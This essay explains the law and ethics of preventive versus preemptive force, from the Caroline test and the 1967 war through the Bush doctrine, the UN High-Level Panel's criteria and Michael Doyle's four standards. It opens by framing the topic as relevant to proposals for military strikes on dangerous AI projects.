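# Accountability for the Preventive Use of Force, and Whether It Could Legitimate Force Against AI Projects

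## What is the difference between preemptive and preventive force?

Preventive force is military action against a threat that is neither under way nor imminent. International law since 1945 has almost entirely barred states from using it on their own authority, but the idea recurs because a threat is often easiest to remove early. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States claimed a broad right to act early. Several scholars replied that such force could be acceptable only from states willing to account for it, by arguing their case in advance and letting an impartial body check their claims afterwards. Some recent proposals for controlling dangerous artificial intelligence would permit military strikes as a final step, which raises the same problem of who may decide to use force and who checks that decision.

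A first strike is *preemptive* if the state launching it believes an attack is imminent, and *preventive* if the state expects the harm later, often at a time it cannot predict. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, define preventive force as military action "in anticipation of harmful actions that are neither presently occurring nor imminent". They include massive human rights violations among these harmful actions, as well as attacks on the striking state. The philosopher Steven Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, uses a narrower definition, in which the striking state fears a future war of aggression against itself.

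In *Computer Network Attacks and Self-Defense*, the international lawyer Yoram Dinstein gives a clear example of preemption. He imagines that on 7 December 1941 American aircraft met the Japanese planes on their way to Pearl Harbor and shot them down over the high seas. He argues that Japan would still have been responsible for the armed attack, even though the Americans fired first. Israel's air strike on Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, on 7 June 1981 is a clear example of prevention. Israel feared a weapon that Iraq might one day build, and no Iraqi attack was imminent. Lubell (2014) recounts in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* that other states condemned the raid for that reason, and that the British government saw "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence".

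Usage varies. Many lawyers prefer "anticipatory self-defence" for force against an imminent attack, and the Oxford handbook chapter *Taming the Doctrine of PreEmption* defines anticipatory and pre-emptive self-defence separately. Governments also have an obvious reason to call a preventive war preemptive.

### The *Caroline* test

As early as the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius required a danger to be immediate before anyone used force against it. But lawyers usually trace the modern test to a later dispute over a steamboat, the Caroline.

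In late 1837, rebels against the British administration in Canada were getting arms and supplies from American sympathisers, some of them carried by an American steamer, the *Caroline*. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River, set fire to the ship at its dock on the American shore, and sent it over the falls. Probably one American died, according to *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018). In 1842 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, and the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, settled the dispute by agreeing on the law and leaving their disagreement about the facts unresolved. Under Webster's formula, Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable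 or excessive.

Lawyers have since drawn three requirements from this sentence and what follows it. The attack must be close (imminence), nothing short of force must be able to stop it (necessity), and the response must be no greater than the danger requires (proportionality). The Nuremberg tribunal relied on the formula when German defendants argued that the invasion of Norway in 1940 had forestalled an Allied landing. It rejected the defence because it found that no landing was imminent.

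The facts of 1837 fit the test badly. A history of the affair by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese shows that the rebels had occupied Canadian territory weeks before the raid and had shelled the Canadian mainland and ships on the river. The militia were hitting the supply line of an attack already in progress. Waxman, who reviewed the book, concedes that he had misdescribed the episode in earlier work. The test therefore owes its authority to the states and courts that adopted it later, and the British raid cannot settle how early a state may strike.

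### Walzer and the war of 1967

Read literally, Webster's words permit little more than a reflex. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which still frames much of the moral debate, Michael Walzer found that too strict, but he also rejected preventive war outright. He argued that a threatened state may fight soldiers who are the instruments of a present aggressive intention, but that soldiers who only might represent some distant danger are, for now, engaged in entirely legitimate activity. A state that attacks them will always be open to the charge that it killed people who were doing nothing wrong.

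Walzer therefore drew the line at "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, a degree of active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. Boastful speeches, insults and the ordinary build-up of an arms race do not meet this standard, unless the build-up breaks some agreed limit.

His test case was the Six Day War. On 14 May 1967 Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began massing troops in the Sinai, after Soviet officials had spread false reports of an Israeli build-up on the Syrian border. Four days later it expelled the United Nations force that stood between the two armies. On 22 May President Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and on 29 May he announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Jordan and then Iraq allied with Egypt, and Israel attacked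 on 5 June.

Walzer thought it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war, and believed Nasser would have been content to keep the straits closed and his army on the border. But Egypt could keep a large army of regulars there indefinitely, while Israel had to rely on reservists it could not keep mobilized for long, so a crisis that diplomacy could not resolve left Israel permanently exposed. Walzer called the Israeli strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation. He acknowledged that this meant a state can be the victim of aggression even when its enemy probably has no immediate intention of attacking.

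This loosens the standard considerably. One of Walzer's three conditions, the danger of waiting, is also the usual argument for preventive war, so only the other two, intent and active preparation, can exclude it. They seem to exclude the strike on Osirak, since building a reactor is hard to describe as active preparation for an attack.

Kurtulus's *The Notion of a "pre-emptive War"* (2007) challenges the common description of the 1967 war as preemptive. Israel did not plead anticipatory self-defence at the time, according to *Does the Six Day War Support "Elongated" Imminence?* (2013), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris that draws on the work of the Belgian scholar Tom Ruys. This weakens the war as a legal precedent, but does little harm to Walzer's moral argument, which rests on the danger Israel faced. An article in the Winter 2026 issue of JUSTICE, a Jewish lawyers' journal,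 still cites 1967 as clear authority for Israel's strike on Iran in June 2025.

### Dinstein and the point of no return

Dinstein asks whether "the die has been cast", rather than how soon the attack will land. Once the attacker has committed itself, the armed attack has in a legal sense begun, and the victim may intercept it without waiting to be hit. The planes bound for Pearl Harbor meet this test, and he suggests that a missile site whose radar has locked on to its target does too. Threats alone do not, and he denies that self-defence can ever be purely preventive. A state must judge by a reasonable interpretation of the information it has at the time, and the coming attack should be blatant to any unbiased observer.

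Elsewhere, in phrases that Lee quotes, Dinstein describes the attacker as having embarked on "an irreversible course of action" that makes the attack "practically unavoidable". The word "practically" matters because a government can recall aircraft by radio or order a missile crew to stand down. The test is easier to apply to machines in motion than to a government that is still deciding what to do. On Walzer's reading of Nasser, Egypt had not committed itself in 1967, so the Israeli strike fails the test. Observers who take the Egyptian moves together as proof of a settled plan conclude that the strike passes.

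Defining an imminent attack as one that will come "very soon" is imprecise, and it is not obvious why timing should matter morally. Drawing on Dinstein, Lee suggests that imminence stands in for something else, possibly what the target has done. A state that has set an attack in motion has arguably made itself liable to a forcible response, unlike one that has only grown stronger.

Another possible difference is whether peaceful alternatives remain. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst 2005) treats imminence as one aspect of necessity, because an imminent attack leaves no time for peaceful measures with a reasonable chance of success. Chatham House, a London research institute, prepared this statement of the law after consulting British specialists.

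Evidence also tends to improve as an attack approaches, but the threat tends to become harder to avert. Buchanan and Keohane point out that Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that the threat was harder to avert by then.

Liability, lack of alternatives and good evidence usually appear together as an attack approaches, so closeness in time is a tolerably good test for them. In 1997, however, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a system of dams, and held that a distant peril could be "imminent" if it was certain and inevitable. Lubell warns against applying this to war, because the court was dealing with an environmental risk that scientists could assess, whereas a state that fears attack has to guess at another government's future intentions. Still, a defender of preventive force could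 use the ruling to argue that imminence is only a proxy for the three conditions, and that a remote but certain danger might meet them. They would then have to prove that the danger was certain.

### The just-war criteria

Philosophers in the just-war tradition test a decision to go to war against a set of criteria known as *jus ad bellum*. Lee lists five:

- **Just cause**: the war answers a sufficiently serious wrong, in the standard case an act of aggression.
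- **Proper authority**: the person or body that decides on war has the standing to do so.
- **Right intention**: the state fights for the just cause and does not use it as cover for some other aim.
- **Last resort**: no peaceful measure offers a reasonable hope of success.
- **Proportionality**: the harm that the force does must not exceed the good it can reasonably promise.

Last resort is the hardest condition for preventive force to meet. The feared aggression lies in the indefinite future, so the state can always try something else first, such as negotiation, new alliances or stronger deterrence. Lee concludes that a preventive war is always a war of choice. A defender of preventive war can reply that the last chance to act *effectively* may come long before the attack does, for instance because a finished weapon would be out of reach. This is a serious reply, but it means the state must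 predict not only the attack but also when it will lose the chance to stop it, and it makes both predictions while wanting to strike.

Lee argues that the danger lies in the intentions of the target's leaders, so an effective preventive war has to remove those leaders, and that wars for regime change cause suffering out of proportion to the good they do. This argument applies much better to an invasion than to a raid like Israel's on Iraq in 1981, which was not an attempt to overthrow the Iraqi government. The difficulty for a limited strike is that its harm is certain and its benefit only probable. Suppose a strike would kill 1,000 people to avert a war that would kill 20,000. If the war has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the strike prevents 2,000 deaths on average, more than it causes, and so passes the crudest test of proportionality. If the chance is one in fifty, it prevents only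 400 and fails. Intelligence agencies can seldom tell one in ten from one in fifty, and Lee cites the political scientist Richard Betts's observation that past arguments for preventive war have proved terribly wrong.

Preventive force is hard to justify under the just cause criterion because the wrong has not yet happened. If each just war criterion is a necessary condition, a war that fails any one of them is unjust. Lee notes that some theorists instead treat the criteria as considerations to weigh, so that a grave enough danger could make up for the war not being a last resort. Nearly every moral defence of preventive force depends on this more flexible reading.

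Lee gives less attention to proper authority, but it is a pressing issue when force is preventive. Anyone can see who attacked whom after tanks cross a border, but when the case for war consists of secret intelligence about a rival's plans, the state that holds the intelligence also judges whether it justifies war.

### What the UN Charter permits

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, states must not threaten or use force against one another. The Charter has two express exceptions.

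One legal route to preventive force is authorisation by the Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council determines under Article 39 whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and may then respond with military force under Article 42. A "threat to the peace" need not be imminent, so the Council can authorise preventive action. Buchanan and Keohane follow what they take to be the view of most authorities, that preventive force is lawful if and only if the Security Council authorises it.

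Such a mandate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the veto to an electrical fuse, because it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict and so keeps it from setting them at war with one another. Dinstein instead sees a record of abuse in which permanent members voted for the interests of their own blocs, and he found little improvement after the Cold War. On either view, the Council will not authorise force against a permanent member or a state that a permanent member is determined to protect.

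The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that invokes it must report to the Council immediately. Dinstein notes that few states have done so. However, the International Court of Justice implied in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that a state that fails to report might lose its claim to self-defence.

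Lawyers have argued since the 1940s over whether those words allow any anticipatory action. Josef Kunz wrote in 1947 that an imminent attack does not suffice under Article 51. Derek Bowett held in 1958 that the article left intact the older customary right to act against an imminent danger. *The 'armed attack' requirement ratione temporis* (Ruys 2011) describes the controversy as continuing, and the International Court has twice declined to settle it. A panel of experts reporting to the UN Secretary-General accepted force against imminent attacks in 2004, as did the Secretary-General himself the following year. Governments remain split. *Self defence*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), reproduces national statements, including one from 2021 in which Brazil insists on a restrictive reading. In another, a government asks whether a state really has no right to act before an enemy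 launches a cyber operation that could kill large numbers of people and might be launched in a split second.

In practice, those who require an actual attack before a state may defend itself differ from those who accept an imminent one less than their dispute suggests. Wilmshurst observes that many in the first group will say an attack has begun once preparations are far advanced and the enemy has both the intent and the capability, while many in the second require much the same before they call an attack imminent. In her text, imminence also depends on more than timing, so a state may consider how grave the attack would be and whether further delay would leave it unable to defend itself.

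It does not extend to prevention, which in Wilmshurst's words "has no basis in international law". She also objects that nobody can judge afterwards whether preventive force was lawful, because it deals with threats that have not materialised. Her objection seems too strong. An inquiry can often establish whether the weapons existed, whether preparations were under way, and whether the attacker's evidence supported what its leaders told the public, even though it cannot establish that the feared war would have happened.

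### Legality and legitimacy

An act is legal if it conforms to the law in force. Legitimacy is the right to decide or to act, and it can diverge from legality. For example, the Security Council had not authorised NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, and the independent commission that examined the war judged it illegal but legitimate.

Writers on war often fail to distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. A state has *normative legitimacy* if it has the moral right to act, whatever anyone thinks, and *sociological legitimacy* if people widely believe it has that right. Walzer makes a normative claim about the 1967 war when he argues that Egypt's conduct entitled Israel to strike. Lubell reports a sociological argument, that most of the international community found the Israeli action acceptable, which could be true even if Walzer were wrong.

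Whether other countries believe a state's case for using force also has practical consequences. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not approved. Two wars prove little, and in 1991 Iraq had also just invaded a neighbour, but the contrast suggests why even a powerful state might care whether others accept its reasons. Their acceptance doesn't establish a right to act, since a government may win it with a forged dossier. A government may also be entitled to act on sound evidence that it cannot reveal, even if it persuades nobody.

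## What did the Bush doctrine claim, and what standards were proposed in reply?

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* (2007), American presidents had always reserved a right to pre-empt an urgent threat, but in 2002 President George W. Bush also claimed a right to disarm an enemy whose weapons might threaten the country later. In his State of the Union address that January, he promised not to "wait on events, while dangers gather" (The American Interest, *The Future of Preemption*, 2005). He gave a fuller version of the claim to graduating cadets at West Point on 1 June, and in September his administration made it official policy in the National Security Strategy.

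### The argument of the 2002 strategy

*Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the fifth chapter of the White House's strategy, argued that deterrence would work less well against "rogue states" and terrorists than it had against the Soviet Union. The chapter described the Soviet Union as a cautious adversary that treated nuclear weapons as a last resort, so the threat of retaliation was enough to restrain it. It defined rogue states as those that brutalise their own people, threaten their neighbours, break treaties, pursue weapons of mass destruction, sponsor terrorism and hate the United States. The administration believed that their leaders were more willing to gamble, and might use such weapons to blackmail the United States into standing aside while they attacked a neighbour. It considered terrorists even harder to deter, because they sought death and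 had no territory to retaliate against.

States had long been entitled under international law to act against an imminent attack, and lawyers had usually looked for a visible sign of one, such as an army, navy or air force mobilising. The Bush administration argued that the new enemies would give no such sign, because they could hide their weapons, deliver them covertly and use them without warning. The United States therefore had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to its adversaries' capabilities and aims. The administration also argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

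That last phrase goes much further than the argument before it. A terrorist cell with orders to strike tonight is an imminent threat even if satellites can't detect it, and a government with a good informant could satisfy the *Caroline* test without any visible mobilisation. Concealment is a reason to accept other kinds of evidence that an attack is close, but not to strike when nobody knows whether one is close, and the administration gave no separate argument for doing so. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* draws the same boundary, requiring virtual certainty about the time, place and author of the coming attack for anticipatory self-defence but not for preventive self-defence.

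The administration nevertheless wrote that the United States would "act preemptively". When the strategy came out, a senior official told reporters that "pre-emption is not a new concept", according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. That was true of preemption in the usual sense, but the strategy stretched the word to cover preventive war as well, as O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) pointed out three months later in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*.

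The strategy included some promises of restraint. Under it, the United States would not use force against every emerging threat, would work with allies towards agreement on which threats were most dangerous, and would act only to eliminate a specific threat. Other nations were not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". But the chapter had no procedure for distinguishing a pretext from a good reason, and the president remained the judge of American claims.

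### Arguments for and against acting early

Defenders of the doctrine had better arguments than the claim that it was old. *The "Bush Doctrine": Can Preventive War Be Justified?* objects that the UN Charter aims to eliminate international violence, even where force would make the world better off by stopping a massacre or removing a regime that would do greater harm later. Acting early may also kill fewer people than acting late. For example, attacking a reactor that is already running can spread radioactive fallout.

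The argument can also apply to a rational enemy. Michael Doyle, a political scientist who had served as a UN assistant secretary-general, rejected the Bush doctrine but accepted part of its reasoning. In a debate recorded in the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), he said that Saddam Hussein had been rational enough not to use chemical weapons against American forces or Israel in the Gulf War. But he argued that if Saddam had had long-range nuclear weapons, he would have been nearly impossible to dislodge from Kuwait, because nobody would have risked a city to free it. Doyle thought this danger justified the UN sanctions that kept Iraq from rearming, and that those sanctions were working when the United States invaded in 2003.

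In *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, Wachter attributes a less careful version of the argument to Vice President Dick Cheney. Under his "one percent doctrine", even a 1 percent chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction justified striking first. A small probability can support early action when it is weighed accurately, but treating it as a certainty exaggerates the expected harm. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a 1 percent chance of it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A government that treats the attack as certain will count all 100,000, and may accept a war that kills 50,000 people to prevent it.

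Most critics worried more about what would happen if other states adopted the rule. Senator John Kerry objected in September 2002 that if the right applied to the United States, it applied to other nations too. Doyle argued that if every state could strike whenever it felt threatened, each would soon be preempting the others' preventive strikes. Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School and a former US assistant secretary of state, called this a hall of mirrors, in which a state responds to "an inkling of a premonition" that the other side feels threatened. The doctrine's reasoning would also have supported an attack on the Soviet Union or China just before it acquired nuclear weapons, and could now support wars between India and Pakistan or between China and Taiwan.

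The United States never tested the doctrine as a legal claim in Iraq. Koh pointed out that the American and British governments based their formal case on a narrower argument, that earlier Security Council resolutions had revived. Preemption gave that case what he called an "aura" and persuaded the public. Later inquiries examined the intelligence behind the war, but no court or international body had to decide whether the adapted idea of imminence was good law.

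### The High-Level Panel and its five criteria

The UN's reply began with its Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. On 23 September 2003 he told the General Assembly that if states reserved a right to act alone or in ad hoc coalitions, their logic was "a fundamental challenge" to the principles that had kept the peace since 1945. He also set up a High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who sat on the panel, recounts the speech in *When is it right to fight?*

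In *A More Secure World* (United Nations, 2004), the panel accepted force against imminent attacks but told states to take their arguments and evidence about more distant threats to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that if the Council refuses to authorize force, there is "by definition" time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later.

This argument is weak as it stands, because a state's last effective chance to stop a weapons programme may come years before anyone uses the weapon. The panel also had a stronger argument, the one Kerry made: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Even if waiting is sometimes the wrong choice, a general permission to act early might cause more unnecessary wars than it prevents disasters. That is a judgement about how states would behave, and the panel did not estimate how many unnecessary wars the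 permission would cause or how many disasters it would prevent.

The panel did not oppose prevention as such, and urged the Council to act earlier and more decisively than it had in the past. To help it decide, the panel listed five questions that the Council should always ask:

1. **Seriousness of threat**: is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify force on the face of it?
2. **Proper purpose**: is the main aim to halt or avert that threat, whatever other motives may be involved?
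3. **Last resort**: has the Council explored every non-military option, with reasonable grounds for thinking that none will work?
4. **Proportional means**: are the scale, duration and intensity of the action the minimum necessary?
5. **Balance of consequences**: is there a reasonable chance of success, with consequences not likely to be worse than those of doing nothing?

These criteria closely resemble those of just-war theory. Seriousness of threat corresponds to just cause, proper purpose corresponds to right intention, and the last two questions each cover part of proportionality. The list omits proper authority because the panel had already assigned it to the Council. The criteria came from *The Responsibility to Protect*, a report on humanitarian intervention by an international commission that Evans had co-chaired. The Japan Times' *Intervention Based on Rules* (2005) notes that the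 report's timing was unlucky, since it appeared in December 2001, when governments were preoccupied with terrorism.

The panel wrote that the criteria would not produce agreement with "push-button predictability". It hoped mainly to make consensus in the Council more likely and to give states less reason to bypass it. In his March 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*, Annan proposed much the same criteria and asked the Council to adopt them in a resolution. World leaders meeting at the UN that September endorsed the responsibility to protect populations from genocide and similar crimes, but left out the criteria for force, which the Council has never adopted.

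Opinions differ on how much that matters. The Strategist's *When may states use force?* describes it as very widely accepted that any use of force must pass the five tests to be legitimate. A critique from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, calls the panel's approach old-style Platonic idealism that ignores the incentives to which states respond. Both can be right, because governments can accept the tests without giving anything up while each applies them in its own favour, and the panel gave nobody the job of checking the results.

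It also had little to offer a state that faces a real danger when a veto blocks the Council from acting. The panel admitted that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, and it proposed reforming the Council from within. Feinstein, Slaughter and Doyle were less willing to wait for such reform.

### The duty to prevent

Eleven months before the panel reported, Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) published *A Duty to Prevent*. Lee Feinstein worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Anne-Marie Slaughter was a dean at Princeton. They agreed that the Bush doctrine of unilateral preemption was failing in Iraq, but wrote that its biggest problem might be that "it does not go far enough". They proposed a collective duty to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of rulers whose power had no internal checks.

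Feinstein and Slaughter modelled this on *The Responsibility to Protect*, which held that a state forfeits some of its protection from intervention if it fails to protect its own people. They reasoned that a closed regime with nuclear weapons also threatens mass murder, and that outsiders may discover its plans too late. In an open society, critics and opponents can expose a dangerous programme. They complained that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats North Korea as if it were Norway, and allows other states to act only once they have clear evidence of a breach.

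The duty to prevent would consist mostly of measures short of war, such as security guarantees, aid, financial sanctions, interception of shipments and prosecution of individual leaders. States would exercise it through a global or regional organisation. Legally, it would mainly shift the burden of proof from the states that suspect a weapons programme to the regime they suspect. Feinstein and Slaughter used Iraq as an example. If large numbers of inspectors had entered the country in 2003, they argued, the inspectors would have found an intention to build weapons but no stocks, and under the existing rules they might have left. Under the duty to prevent, the Security Council could have named Iraq as a special concern from the start, kept the inspectors there and sought to try Saddam Hussein for the crimes of the 1980s.

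Evans (2004), whose commission had inspired the proposal, objected in *Uneasy Bedfellows* that it judged regimes by "what people are rather than what they do", which he thought as dangerous in international law as in domestic law. He thought its standard of proof was too low and that it allowed action without the Council too readily. He also feared that governments already suspicious of humanitarian intervention would reject the responsibility to protect if it were tied to a much broader proposal. His commission's principle allowed coercion only in response to large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that was under way or about to begin, and he found no comparable limit in the duty to prevent.

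One of his charges is a little unfair. He says Feinstein and Slaughter thought Saddam's power, record and stated aims were enough to warrant intervention. In their article, the sentence about Saddam describes an argument the United States could not make under existing law, and the remedy they propose is inspection and prosecution. But he is right that they never say when non-military measures have failed and force may begin. They also exempt China, even Mao's China, because they think the duty should apply only where it can produce good results. That may be prudent, but it means that a regime's danger to others does not settle whether the duty applies to it, and a regime that notices this has a reason to become too strong to coerce.

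Evans's own rule of thumb was that the less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence for it, the more multilateral support a state needs before it uses coercion. This usefully requires more agreement in cases where a single government is most likely to be wrong.

### Doyle's four standards

Doyle thought that the *Caroline* test was too strict and the Bush doctrine much too loose. The Security Council had a lawful power of prevention but no agreed standards for using it, so nobody could say when a refusal to act was irresponsible. In lectures at Princeton in 2006, and then in his book *Striking First*, he proposed four standards to guide the Council, and to guide a state that is thinking of acting without it:

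- **Lethality**: how much loss of life the threat would cause if nobody removed it.
- **Likelihood**: how probable the harm is, judging from announced threats and past aggression as well as power, ideology and type of regime.
- **Legitimacy**: whether the response is proportionate and necessary, and follows real deliberation.
- **Legality**: how far the target has broken the law, and how far the state using force tries to stay within it.

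According to Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018), Doyle describes the standards as "multiplicative", so a high degree of one can make up for a relative lack of another. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* (2007), the philosopher Jeff McMahan replied that the list omits a condition, the liability of the people under attack.

Doyle added a procedure to the standards. He imagined a terrorist group that has attacked American embassies, has announced that it will attack again, and is acquiring a nuclear weapon in a country whose government will not stop it. In his procedure, the president should tell Congress, then present the evidence to the Security Council. If a permanent member vetoes action that the merits and past cases support, the president should return to Congress for a declaration of war, make one last attempt at diplomacy, and then order a strike designed to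 spare civilians. A national commission and a Security Council commission would investigate afterwards. Doyle conceded that publicity would give the terrorists a chance to hide the weapon, but thought that fewer mistakes and a chance of lawful action justified that risk.

### The standards applied to Cuba

Doyle's best-known example is the missile crisis of October 1962. American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers debated an air strike and an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Doyle thinks the blockade was justified prevention but that an invasion would not have been.

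The threat scored very high on lethality. Stigler (2016) notes in *The Danger of False Peril* that, by some estimates, a nuclear exchange between the superpowers would have killed over 200 million people. Likelihood is much harder to judge. The Soviet Union had strong reason to expect retaliation, and a surprise attack from Cuba would have been close to suicide. But even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the missiles would cause such a war meant an expected loss of 2 million lives.

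The blockade did fairly well on legitimacy. It used little force and gave the Soviet government time to reconsider. Kennedy's advisers had debated the alternatives for days, and the Organization of American States backed the measure. An air strike would have looked much less legitimate. Koh quotes Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, as saying during the crisis that he now knew how Tojo, Japan's prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor, felt.

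The case for the blockade was weakest on legality. Cuba had agreed to host the missiles, no treaty forbade them, and the United States had similar missiles in Turkey. The Security Council had not authorised the blockade. Doyle answers that all such measures break the law to some degree, and that a blockade intrudes on a country's sovereignty far less than an invasion and occupation. Because he multiplies his standards together, high lethality and a restrained response can make up for doubtful legality.

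Kennedy's own estimate of the risk, however, casts doubt on this verdict. Stigler reports that he put the chance of war with the Soviet Union during the crisis at "between one in three and even". If war meant the full exchange, the lower figure implies about 67 million expected deaths. On that estimate, the blockade was proportionate only if leaving the missiles alone was even riskier, and it is hard to see why it would have been. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and some of the danger would have existed whatever he did. Even so, the fact that the blockade was safer than an invasion does not show that it was safer than negotiating over the missiles in private.

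### Does multiplication make the standards too easy to satisfy?

Doyle gives no numerical scale and says that the standards are not a recipe, so the numbers here only illustrate how the standards combine. Suppose that each standard is scored from 0 to 1, and that a barely acceptable case scores 0.5 on all four. The pass mark is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. If a threat has the maximum lethality of 1 but a likelihood of only 0.1, and the response scores 0.8 on both legitimacy and legality, the product is 0.064, which passes. The same case would fail under a rule that required at least 0.5 on every standard, because its likelihood score is far below 0.5.

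Multiplying the scores is still stricter than adding them. An imaginary threat has a likelihood of zero, which makes the product zero, whereas a sum could be high enough to pass because of the other three scores. But this safeguard works only if the attacker admits that the threat is impossible. Governments seldom admit that, and Koh recalled Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's defence secretary, insisting that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

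The problem is worse if lethality is a count of deaths with no upper limit, because a tenfold rise in the feared death toll then cancels a tenfold fall in its probability. A one in 100,000 chance of losing 100 million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, twice as many as an even chance of losing 1,000 people. An intelligence agency might defend an estimate of an even chance, but nobody can distinguish one in 100,000 from one in ten million, and that difference would decide which threat counts for more.

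In the Cuban example, lethality and likelihood describe the threat, so they are the same whether Kennedy blockades the island or invades it. Only legitimacy and legality can separate the two options. Suppose the blockade scores 0.8 on legitimacy and 0.5 on legality, and an invasion scores 0.2 on each. The products are 0.4 and 0.04, so the blockade scores ten times as high whatever the threat. This gives Doyle's ranking, but it doesn't rule out the invasion. If a threat is just grave enough to justify the blockade, a threat ten times as grave would justify the invasion too. Ruling out the invasion altogether requires treating legitimacy as a limit that no amount of danger can override.

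Requiring a minimum score on each standard would fix most of this, and multiplication would then serve only to compare cases that meet every minimum. A minimum matters most for likelihood, because secret intelligence affects that standard most and outsiders find it hardest to check.

Doyle applies his standards strictly enough to reject the invasion of Iraq and, on the evidence available in 2008, an attack on Iran. The measures he approves include the sanctions on apartheid South Africa, the Cuban blockade and the American operations against al-Qaeda in 1998. Banta notes that several critics complain that many of the examples defenders of preventive war offer aren't preventive war. Israel's attack in 1967 is the exception, and Doyle calls it a legitimate preventive war that fails the *Caroline* test.

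Koh worried that others could misuse the four standards. In 2000 he spent three days in meetings with Kim Jong Il, the ruler of North Korea, who made many threats. Koh said a clever lawyer could have argued that what he heard met all four standards and justified an attack, which would have been a mistake. He preferred a flat prohibition, because he predicted that if unilateral force were allowed as a last resort, it would soon become the first resort. A leader who felt compelled to break the prohibition would know at the time that the act was illegal, but could plead necessity afterwards, like a driver who runs a red light to save a bus full of children.

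Doyle answered that leaders will sometimes break the law anyway, and that it is better for them to argue the matter in Congress and the Security Council first than to decide alone and think of excuses later. The two positions are closer than they sound because, as Christopher Preble points out in a Cato Journal review of *Striking First*, Doyle ends by denying that unilateral force is legal or authorised in advance unless it meets the *Caroline* test. The remaining dispute is whether publishing standards for breaking the law would restrain leaders or encourage them.

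Preble's main complaint is that Doyle and his commentators mostly assume that preventive war works. Even when a threat is lethal and likely, attacking it can leave everyone worse off, as the occupation of Iraq suggested. The panel's fifth criterion covers this directly. Doyle can include it under proportionality, but that does little to restrain a government that can meet the standard by predicting an easy victory.

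### What became of the doctrine

The Bush administration's second National Security Strategy, in March 2006, stated that the role of preemption had not changed. It repeated that uncertainty about the time and place of an attack need not rule out force, but expressed a strong preference for dealing with weapons programmes through diplomacy.

Barack Obama's first strategy, in 2010, dropped the doctrine. It committed the United States to exhaust other options before war whenever it could and to seek to adhere to the standards governing the use of force, but it reserved a right to act unilaterally if necessary. The break was smaller than it appeared, since Obama had said during the 2008 campaign that he might act against terrorists in Pakistan if its government did nothing, and Doyle observed at the time that every recent president had accepted some version of the claim. Donald Trump's 2017 strategy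 focused on rivalry with China and Russia and did not restore a general doctrine of preemption. Joe Biden's 2022 strategy described force as a last resort but kept "other means" available if diplomacy failed to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon.

The current strategy, which the second Trump administration published in late 2025, declares a predisposition to non-interventionism and a high bar for justified intervention. It also counts the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a success. The administration thus endorses a strike on a weapons programme without giving a general rule for when such strikes are permissible, whereas the Bush administration published a rule that critics could cite against it. American lawyers still disagree about what the rule should be, and the Federalist Society's *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum* (2026) discussed whether a lower threshold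 for force would make the world safer.

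## How would the scheme of advance justification and later review work?

Published standards do little to restrain a government that can exaggerate its evidence and lose nothing when the truth comes out. To discourage such exaggeration, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed in *The Preventive Use of Force* that a state planning a preventive war should sign a contract beforehand, defend its evidence before other states, and let an impartial body examine the results, with penalties if its claims proved false. They borrowed a definition of accountability that includes punishment from the political scientist Andreas Schedler, but broadened "punishment" to mean any penalty.

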